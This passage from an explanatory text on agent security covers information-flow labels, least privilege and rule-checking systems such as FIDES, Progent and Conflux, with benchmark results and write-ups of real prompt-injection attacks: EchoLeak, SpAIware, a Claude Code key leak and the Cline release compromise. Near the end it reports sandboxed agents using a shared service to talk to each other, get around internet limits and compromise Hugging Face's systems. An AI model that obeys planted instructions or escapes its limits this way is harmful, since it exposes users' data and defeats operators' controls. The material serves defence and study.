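The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for their labelling scheme is called explicit secrecy. To define it, they consider one particular sequence of steps that an agent might take and represent its effect on the stored data as a function *g*. Two versions of the data, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, are equivalent to an outsider if they have the same public contents, even if their secrets differ. Explicit secrecy requires that

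*d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub> ⇒ *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

where =<sub>L</sub> means "has the same public contents as". If the agent follows the same steps, changing a secret cannot change anything an outsider can read. An agent that copied a password into a public comment would violate this condition, because a different password would produce a different comment.

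The condition does not cover the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent has two public web pages stored in variables and reads a private memo about whether its user's company will buy a competitor. It then sends an outsider the first page if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. The permitted-flow rule allows either message because both pages are public, but an outsider who knows the arrangement can learn the answer from which page arrives. This is called an indirect, or implicit, flow. Information can also leak through the order of the agent's tool calls, or whether it makes a call at all.

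Timing can also leak information despite the guarantee. If an agent takes longer to reply when it finds a certain name in a private file, someone who measures the delay may be able to tell whether the name is there. The size of the messages the agent sends over a network can also reveal information. The formal model includes neither timing nor message size, so the proof does not apply to these leaks.

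How much these leaks matter depends on the secret. An attacker who gets one bit from each choice would need 256 choices to extract a 256-bit encryption key, and the operator might notice so many strange actions. Fourteen choices would be enough for a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possibilities, and one would be enough for the memo about the takeover.

A stronger guarantee, non-interference, would also cover indirect flows. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that might read secrets. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in Android apps, make the same compromise as FIDES.

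Individual tools can still have stricter rules. The triage agent's `post_comment` checks the confidentiality of the whole context, so it blocks every comment after the agent has read a private file, even if the agent is only choosing between two harmless comments. This rule is close to what non-interference would require, and it is also why the agent cannot quote source code without approval.

### First results with FIDES

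Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. AgentDojo has no security labels, so the researchers added their own. They labelled a field, such as the body of an email, as untrusted throughout if any of the benchmark's attacks used it.

With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed the following shares of tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
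|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with label checks, but 34 points lower than that of the ordinary agent without them. FIDES did worst on travel, where many tools could run in an untrusted context anyway and using variables mainly added chances for GPT-4o to make mistakes. It did better with o1, a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks and increasing its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks to 16 points.

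The stock attack hijacked the ordinary agent 152 times and FIDES 21 times when its label checks were off. Without the checks, the model could still open a hidden variable and obey the text inside. With checks on, no attack hijacked any of the agents. Hiding untrusted text reduced hijackings, but only the checks ensured that opening the text could not lead to a forbidden action.

The count of zero is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers based their labels on where the benchmark plants its attacks, so the test could not measure what happens when a developer mislabels a source. The count also includes only attacks that broke the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded a few successes even with checks on, which the researchers removed after inspecting them. Some of the cases they reclassified across the experiment were actions FIDES had blocked, but others were actions the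 policy permitted, such as sending a Slack message without a link.

Testing with a fixed attack is less of a weakness here than in tests of trained models, because rewording a command does not change its label. An adaptive attacker would have to exploit something else, such as a mislabelled source or a harmful action that the policy allows.

Many of FIDES's failures were intended, such as those on banking tasks where reading a file of instructions made the context untrusted. Others were avoidable, as in one Slack task where the model fetched a list of channels that made its context untrusted, even though the user had already named the right channel. Costa and colleagues tested a version without restricted answers such as yes or no, so the results do not show how much those would help.

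In one of the successes, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, but the description of one transaction was hidden in a variable. The model decided from the amount that the transaction was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. FIDES correctly allowed this, because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. But the description might have led the model to decide differently, so complying with the policy does not guarantee a good decision.

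### Asking for approval less often

These completion rates count a task as failed if the policy blocks a necessary action. In practice, an agent would often ask the user for approval instead. Many products already ask before almost every consequential action. In the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, GitHub's Copilot assistant can run read-only tools without approval but must ask before running others. Asking provides some protection against both attacks and mistakes, as long as the user considers each request.

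Users who see many approval requests tend to stop considering them, which is called approval fatigue or confirmation fatigue. A fair comparison between agents therefore has to count interruptions as well as completed tasks. An unprotected agent that completes 90% of its tasks is less impressive if a person has to check every action.

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures for this. The first is the total number of human approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it can complete with at most *k* approvals each. When *k* is zero, this is the share it completes entirely on its own. They compared four agents on AgentDojo, and the results with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, were as follows:

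| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone removed about a third of the approvals, because the agent had to ask only about calls that failed a check. Hiding untrusted text in variables removed many more.

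Prudentia uses the same enforcement as FIDES but also shows the model the current label of its context and the policy for each tool, so that it can plan with them. Before opening a hidden variable, the model has to explain why this is necessary and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the text or open it without endorsement. If no consequential action will follow, opening it without endorsement avoids interrupting the user. A bad plan can waste the user's time or fail the task, but the policy check still blocks any call that violates the policy.

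Compared with FIDES, Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without any, but these gains came with different models. With o4-mini, approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2, or from about one for every two completed tasks to about one for every four. The overall completion rate also fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. The 9-point gain was with o3-mini, where the number of approvals fell only slightly.

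Prudentia needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, which simulates GitLab and Reddit and plants commands in their posts. Across four models, attacks diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. However, the user only asked for a comment or an upvote, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do. In realistic work, most of the remaining approvals will probably come from tasks where the agent must do so.

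No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent would need and assumed that the user would grant every legitimate request and refuse every malicious one. People would probably pay more attention to each request if there were 19 instead of 37, but they did not test this. Endorsement could offset some of the benefit of fewer requests, since each one may require the user to read a whole document instead of checking one action.

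The content of an approval request may matter as much as how often the user sees one. In FIDES and Prudentia, labels trigger each request, so an attacker cannot suppress it but may still be able to influence its text. In Microsoft's triage example, the developer chose to turn refusals into approval requests, so a maintainer who clicks "approve" without thinking could still publish the passwords. The request identifies the tool and the label that caused the problem. It would be more useful if it also included the proposed comment and a warning that the agent had just read a stranger's bug report.

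Human approval also catches errors unrelated to security. A model can misunderstand a request and book the wrong flight using only trusted data, and checking the labels won't catch the mistake. Kolluri and colleagues therefore argue that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not in general. A developer might reasonably use labels to determine whether an agent can post a routine comment, and still require a person to confirm a large payment.

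## Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs

Information-flow control restricts what an agent does with data it has already read. Developers can also restrict which data and tools the agent can access. If the triage agent can't open the file of passwords, the system doesn't need a label to keep the passwords out of a public comment.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, 1975). The main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even when no one is attacking the system. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

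Least privilege is different from isolation, which separates programs so that they cannot affect each other. A developer might isolate the triage agent well by running it in a container, cut off from the rest of the machine, but still give it far too much privilege by providing a key that can change any of the project's files on GitHub.

Least privilege differs from what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which means letting a program use data while preventing it from releasing that data. Information-flow control is designed to provide confinement.

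Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a system refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. The argument is the same as for strict default labels. Developers notice a missing permission sooner than a missing prohibition.

### The confused deputy

A program can do harm with a privilege that it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler (a program that translates source code) stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file there, so Tymshare let it write to files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

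Customers could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs would not have worked. The compiler could not refuse to save output in SYSX, because some customers might have a legitimate reason to put files there. A check for the name BILL would not have protected the directory's other sensitive files. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some of its programs needed more than two kinds of authority.

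Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and each customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not have made the compiler write to it.

The triage agent is a confused deputy when it follows an instruction in a bug report to open the password file. The project gave it that access, but it is using it for a stranger. Capabilities would not solve this problem as neatly as they solved Hardy's, because a model that holds several might use the wrong one. However, the surrounding software can give the agent fewer of them. If the agent has capabilities only for one bug report and the public source code, the stranger can still name the password file, but the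 agent cannot open it.

### Where developers can cut permissions

An agent's permissions come from several parts of the system, and a developer can narrow each one:

| Permission | Broad version | Narrower version for the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | All four tools on every run | No `write_file` unless the task is to correct a file |
| Arguments | Comments on any issue | Comments only on the issue it is handling |
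| Credentials | A permanent key to all the owner's projects | A key to one project that expires after an hour |
| Files | Everything on the disk | The folder of published source code |
| Network | Any address | Only GitHub's own service |

Removing tools is the simplest of these, but it is often too coarse. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that asks a model to choose the necessary tools before the agent starts and removes the rest. That defence completed fewer tasks and let through more attacks than the paper's own system, which also checks the arguments passed to tools. The user's task and the attacker's goal may both require the same tool, such as one for sending money, so the system has to check who would receive the payment.

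An agent's credentials limit what it can do on an outside service, even if the agent's own software fails. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program a token with limited "scopes", such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. Stanley and colleagues describe Miniscope, which finds the smallest set of scopes a task needs and asks the user to approve them temporarily or permanently. Temporary approval is safer because a command planted after the token expires cannot use it. Saltzer and Schroeder were similarly wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier permission check, since the permission may have changed.

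How well a limit on file access holds depends on which part of the system enforces it. In all four of the OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who took over the text-processing code could therefore interfere with the file access controls. The operating system can enforce the same limit from outside the agent, where the agent's code can't change it.

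Network limits need similar care. An agent restricted to one approved website can still leak data if strangers can read what it posts there. Even a command that only tests a connection can leak a secret included in the address it looks up.

GAAP organises permissions by private detail and recipient rather than by tool, so one decision by the user can cover many different tool calls. The recipients are not always obvious. For example, saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, and emailing it reveals it to the email provider as well as the person it is sent to.

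### A rule set for the triage agent

Suppose a maintainer asks the triage agent to reply to issue number 412, and the project's source code is public. A suitable set of rules for that run could be very short:

```
allow read_issue(number)         when number == 412
allow read_file(path)            when path starts with "src/"
allow post_comment(issue, text)  when issue == 412
```

The reference monitor blocks any call that matches none of these rules. The agent can read the report, look up source code and reply. If the planted command leads the agent to request `config/secrets.txt`, the monitor blocks the request because the path does not start with `src/`. It also blocks every call to `write_file`, because no rule covers that tool.

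Even rules this simple can contain a mistake. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so `src/../config/secrets.txt` starts with `src/` but leads to the passwords. The monitor has to work out the file's real location before it applies the rule.

If the maintainer wants the agent to correct a typo in the installation guide, the developer can add a rule that allows `write_file` for that one document. A planted command could then damage the guide but nothing else. That might still be serious, since an attacker could replace the download link with a link to malicious software.

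The rules also don't restrict the text of the comment, so if the source code were private, the agent could publish it under the third rule. A rule that searched comments for private code would be easy to evade because the model could reword or encode the code, so this case needs confidentiality labels.

### Limits on combinations of permissions

Permissions that are reasonable individually can be dangerous together. In June 2025, Willison called the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. If the agent lacks any one of the three, this kind of theft is not possible.

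Microsoft's original triage agent has all three parts of the trifecta. The rule set above removes its access to private data, so it can safely keep the other two. Users can also create the trifecta by accident, for example by connecting an agent to their mailbox with one company's tool and to the web with another's. Neither company would necessarily know about the other's tool.

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of the following properties:

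- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file or buying something.

A developer can apply either rule just by looking at a list of the agent's permissions. Information-flow control is more precise because it lets an agent have all three abilities and blocks an action only when the agent has combined them in a way the policy forbids.

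The Rule of Two also allows some pairs of properties that can cause harm. An agent that reads strangers' reports and edits a public installation guide satisfies the rule because it has no access to private data, but a planted command could still make it insert a malicious link into the guide. Willison raised this objection soon after Meta published the rule. The rule is also weak across sessions, because an agent's stored memory can carry untrusted text from one session into the next.

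### Why phone permissions are a poor model

Android already has a permission system for apps. The developer, who knows what an app does, chooses its permissions from a fixed list, and the user sees the request. This works reasonably well because most apps have a fixed purpose, although users often grant more than an app needs.

An agent's purpose changes with each request, and, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, there is no app developer to choose its permissions in advance. Shi and colleagues give the example of an email-sending tool. The agent needs it when the user asks it to send Alice an update, but when the user asks for a summary of unread emails, the tool is useful mainly to an attacker. A permanent set of permissions that covers both tasks gives the agent more access than either one needs.

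When a task depends on data the agent has yet to read, such as a list of jobs in an email, the agent may discover partway through that it needs another tool. An attacker's command also arrives as text in a tool result that gives the agent a reason to use a new tool.

It is also unclear where to enforce a rule. A user might tell an agent not to share the sales figures, but the agent could share them through an email, a shell command or a form on a website, so someone has to translate the rule into a check on each. An operating system and a browser each control a different kind of action, while an agent turns a general request into low-level operations with no layers in between.

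### Writing new rules for each task

One response is to have a model write the rules whenever the user gives the agent a new task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca that does this. The model that writes the rules sees the user's request, descriptions of the tools and some information the developer trusts, but never the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the rules. The design resembles the dual LLM pattern, except that it isolates the model that writes the rules and lets the planner read everything.

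In one example, the user, Alice, asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The rules allow the agent to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid it from deleting any email. Each rule comes with a short explanation that a person can check.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, on 20 tasks involving files and email. They compared it with an agent that had no rules and with two fixed sets of rules:

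| Rules | Average tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, forbidding only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0.0 |

The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. The agent without rules obeyed even when its task was only to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails said. This is encouraging, but the test used only one planted email, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves.

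The rules are limited by how well the model understands what the user wants. In the urgent-email example, the rules still allow the agent to send a confidential document to the wrong colleague. The model also writes the rules without seeing any untrusted text, so it cannot predict which actions a task such as "do what my manager's email says" will require. Giving the model more information would help, but would also give attackers more ways to influence it. Conseca already trusts email addresses and file names, and Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an address could contain a command.

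Conseca also checks each action separately, so its rules cannot distinguish the first reply from the thousandth, even though sending a thousand replies may be unacceptable when sending one is fine.

### Changing the rules during a task

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, lets the rules change as the agent works. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. For each call, the monitor checks the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither. The agent receives an explanation of each refusal so it can try another way to complete the task.

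A model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone. After a tool call, it decides without seeing the result whether the result could justify changing the rules, so a planted command cannot influence that decision. It reads the result and proposes new rules only if it decides that a change could be justified.

The system then compares the new rules with the old ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow, and *P*′ is the proposed replacement, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

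*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones would block. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the old rules allow payments up to $100 and the new ones allow up to $50, the new rules allow nothing extra. If the new limit is $200, they allow a payment of $150 that the old rules would block, so the change needs approval.

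Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the jobs in an email from Alice:

1. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email and using Slack. These add permissions, so someone has to approve them.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits Slack messages to that recipient. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
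4. One of the recent messages contains a command to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the model is fooled and proposes a rule that allows this, the solver detects the new permission and the system asks for approval again.

Between approvals, the set of permitted actions can therefore only shrink, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. But the solver cannot distinguish a legitimate request for more permissions from a malicious one. The requests in steps 2 and 4 both come from text in an email, and the person approving them has to notice the difference. Only 6% of the changes in Shi and colleagues' tests needed approval, which should make careless approval less likely.

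### How well Progent works

On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion. The rate varied with how the system handled changes to the rules:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules, never changed | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, all new permissions approved automatically | 1.0% |
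| A careful person reviews the rules and any new permissions | 0% |

Shi and colleagues used automatic approval for their main result to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing in that test, and the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules. The initial rules provided most of the protection, probably because most of the benchmark's requests make the necessary actions fairly clear.

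The attacks in that test were fixed in advance. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, including one that told the rule-writing model to permit all tools, but these raised the attack success rate only slightly. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used malicious tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped all of them because a person could specify which tools to trust.

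Progent also helps agents whose models already resist injection. For Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The results do not cover attacks that use only actions the task requires. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel, reasoning that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily. Progent also doesn't prevent the agent from giving a misleading answer, because it checks only tool calls.

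Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as the agent and also wrote the rules. They used the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's four settings, paired each task with every attacker goal in that setting, and ran the whole test three times. They also wrote their own adaptive attack, which described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would permit it when writing the rules.

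| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

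Progent reduced the average attack success rate from about 39% to about 6% in two of the three settings. In the third, workspace, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so Progent's effect could not be measured.

The adaptive attack's results are weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The attack did worse than the ordinary one on average, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey it. They tried only one such attack, wrote it by hand and did not optimise it, unlike the attackers who broke most of the model-level defences. Their company also has a commercial interest in a good result because it develops security tools based on the same approach as Progent. They are open about these limitations.

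The more important finding may be that the agent completed 40% fewer tasks with Progent than without it. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw little loss in task completion with GPT-4o, so a small model probably writes rules that are too strict or wrong. But the problem may not be limited to small models. Narisetty and colleagues cite results from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, in which Progent also blocked legitimate actions.

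### Whether a rule matches the request

Progent's guarantees all depend on its rules being right, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. The paper adds that a malicious tool result could lead Progent to relax its rules during an update. The solver's check addresses this risk as long as whoever approves new permissions refuses the bad ones. But the check does not show that the rules are right, because it compares one set of rules with another, not with what the user meant.

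*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what it would take to prove that an agent's formal rules match the user's ordinary-language request. In every situation the agent could reach, the rules must allow an action exactly when the request authorises it. An attacker may be able to use any excess permissions, and the agent may fail at its task if the rules allow too little.

Nobody can check this condition directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. If a maintainer asks the triage agent to "deal with the duplicate reports", that could mean labelling, closing or deleting them. A model can predict which one the maintainer meant, and another model can check the prediction, but both can be wrong.

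The paper divides the problem into three parts, all unsolved. The system needs definitions of terms that requests leave undefined, such as which data is "sensitive" or which websites are "trusted". It also needs a reliable way to compare the request with the rules, which may mean restricting how people phrase requests or how complex the rules can be. Finally, the method that writes the rules should come with a limit on how far the rules can differ from the request, even as the request changes.

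For now, a rule generated by a model is closer to a good guess than to a security guarantee, even if software enforces it perfectly. But an enforced rule that is wrong may still be much safer than no rule. If the model writes a rule that lets a triage agent close reports when the maintainer only wanted it to add labels, the rule still prevents the agent from opening the password file.

### Using the permissions people already have

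Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, a paper from November 2026, avoid generating rules by relying on permissions that an organisation has already assigned. Most companies keep records of which employees may change a customer's account or approve a payment. In Conflux, an agent may take an action only if everyone who influenced that action would have permission to take it. If *C* is the set of people whose information influenced action *a*, and *P*(*u*, *a*) means that person *u* has permission for it, the condition is

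*P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in *C*

In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ben's report supplies part of the new record, so both of them have influenced the update. Conflux therefore lets the agent make the change only if Ava and Ben both have permission to update the record. If an outsider had written the report, Conflux would refuse the update.

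Conflux directly addresses the confused deputy problem. Tymshare's compiler could use the company's authority for a customer's purposes, but under Conflux, the customer's influence would have removed any authority the customer did not share. Progent cannot apply such a rule because it checks an argument's value but not where it came from.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action can exceed the permissions of anyone who influenced it, provided that five assumptions hold:

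- Every relevant action goes through the check.
- The system accurately records everyone who influenced the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action it carries out is the one it checked, under the permissions in force at that moment.
- The set of people who influenced the action is known and is not empty.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because it requires provenance records as accurate as those a labelling system needs. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a document that names only her as its author, the check may pass when it should fail.

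The order in which an agent reads things also matters, because each new author can only reduce what the agent may do. If the agent carries out Ava's action before it opens a document from someone with fewer permissions, the action goes ahead. If it opens the document first, Conflux may block the action even if the document is unrelated to it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order in advance or reading some documents in a separate branch of the task. Neither helps when a single action has to combine information from both people.

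Like FIDES, Conflux can be very restrictive with text from strangers. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can create a calendar event when Ava asks, but not after it has read an outsider's document, because the outsider isn't allowed to create events in her calendar.

The main theorem would not necessarily protect the triage agent's passwords. Conflux would stop a stranger's report from changing a project file, because strangers have no permission to change it. But anyone may comment on a public issue, and the theorem does not cover messages or the disclosure of secrets. Preventing a leak through a comment would depend on Conflux's separate checks on who may read information and who may see a message.

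There is little evidence yet on how well Conflux works in practice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many tasks an agent could complete with it. Their AgentDojo runs only involved reading data, so they did not test whether Conflux blocks harmful actions or how often it blocks useful ones.

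## The three controls tested on recorded attacks

Attacks on real products test these controls differently from benchmarks, because the products already had some defences. Three of the four cases below are demonstrations by security researchers. In the fourth, an outsider published an unauthorised version of a popular program.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chat messages. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack, found by the security research group Aim Labs, that let an outsider steal this material by sending an employee a single email. The email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee asked about one of them. It contained instructions, addressed to the reader, to put the most sensitive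 information available into the address of an image. Copilot followed them and included the image in its answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it tried to load the image and sent the information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

The attack got past all of Copilot's defences. A classifier screened incoming text for injections but missed the email, which never mentioned AI and seemed to address its human recipient. A filter removed links to outside websites but missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that would contact an outside server on request.

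None of these defences compared the source of the information with its destination. The permitted-flow rule does, and it could have stopped the theft on its own. Copilot's answer contained private company data, so no part of it should have gone to a server outside the company. But Microsoft would have had to apply the rule when displaying answers and treat the approved service as a route to outsiders. A monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed the leak, because Copilot never made a tool call to send the data.

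Ravia describes the attack as a breach of least privilege, because an email from outside the company should not be able to draw on internal data. Narrower read permissions would have helped little, though, since Copilot is meant to search both email and internal documents. Preventing it from displaying outside images would have stopped this version of the attack. Aim Labs also built a version that used a link for the employee to click, so the restriction would have had to cover links too.

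A quarantined model would have helped only if it had read the email separately from the private documents. If it had read them together, it could have written the same image address. Training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text might have defeated this email, but not necessarily a reworded one.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia doesn't describe the fix, but thinks no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack.

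### SpAIware

ChatGPT's memory feature saves information about a user for later conversations. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant a false memory instructing ChatGPT to send an attacker everything the user typed from then on, along with ChatGPT's replies. The Mac app leaked the text through the address of an invisible image, according to *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

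Rehberger reported leaks through images in April 2023, and in December OpenAI added a check on outside addresses to the web version of ChatGPT. But each version had to run the check itself, and the new Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 without it. This was a failure of complete mediation, because some routes bypassed the check.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024 by closing the image channel. This narrowed what the app could do and was enough to stop the theft, but a web page could still make ChatGPT save a false memory. Rehberger had reported that problem in May, and OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue.

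An integrity label could have prevented the false memory. The software could have refused to save memories while a web page was in the context, or saved them with an untrusted label. Neither measure would have protected the current conversation, which the page could still have leaked through an image. The permitted-flow rule would have stopped both leaks if OpenAI had applied it to images.

Separating instructions from data could have helped only when ChatGPT first read the page. Once the command was in memory, it looked like one of the user's own preferences, which ChatGPT is supposed to follow.

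### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read a project's files freely but needed the user's approval to run most shell commands. Rehberger discovered that the supposedly harmless exceptions included commands for testing network connections and looking up addresses. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how text in a source file could make the agent put a secret key in an address and look it up, which sent the key to a server Rehberger controlled.

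The model refused his first, direct attempts. It also refused to contact well-known security-testing sites, but it accepted an indirect request that used an ordinary address. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models often refuse injections because they resemble familiar attacks.

Least privilege would have been enough here. Rehberger proposed removing four commands from the list, so that the agent would have to ask before using them. Limiting the network addresses the agent could reach would not have relied on the user's judgement, provided the limit also covered address lookups. Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and fixed the flaw by 6 June. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

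Labels would have been less reliable. A shell command can read a file and send its contents in one step, so a secret can leave the machine without entering the model's context. A system that labelled only what the model had read would have detected no private data. A rule against running shell commands in an untrusted context would have blocked the leak, but coding agents routinely read other people's code, so their users would have had to approve many commands.

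Claude Code later had a similar flaw. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the agent could fetch any page on huggingface.co without asking, even though outsiders can publish AI models there.

### The Cline release

A real case from 2026 closely resembles Microsoft's example of the triage agent. In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding assistant of the same name, set up an agent to sort the issues on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

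Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how this exposed the keys the company used to publish its software. The agent could read Cline's code but not change it. However, it shared a cache, a temporary store of files, with the automated process that built new releases. Someone who took control of the agent through an issue could leave altered files in the cache, and the release process would then run them with access to the publishing keys.

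The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, a service that distributes software. On 17 February, someone used the exposed key to publish a version of Cline that also installed the agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw was not malicious, but the same person could have installed malware instead. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

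Least privilege would have prevented this, because sorting issues doesn't require a shell. Cline itself concludes that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A rule against running commands after reading untrusted text would also have worked. Here that would have amounted to removing the shell, since every run began by reading a stranger's issue.

Confidentiality labels on the agent's context would not have helped, because the agent never had to read the keys. The release process also trusted files because of where they were stored, which zero trust forbids. If it had treated the cache as untrusted, the altered files could not have reached the keys.

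Cline has since stopped using caches in any process that handles publishing keys. It has replaced its permanent npm keys with credentials tied to a particular build, and any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

Shared services can defeat isolation even without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes shared a service for downloading software. The agents used it to communicate with each other and get around limits on their internet access, then compromised Hugging Face's systems.

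### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

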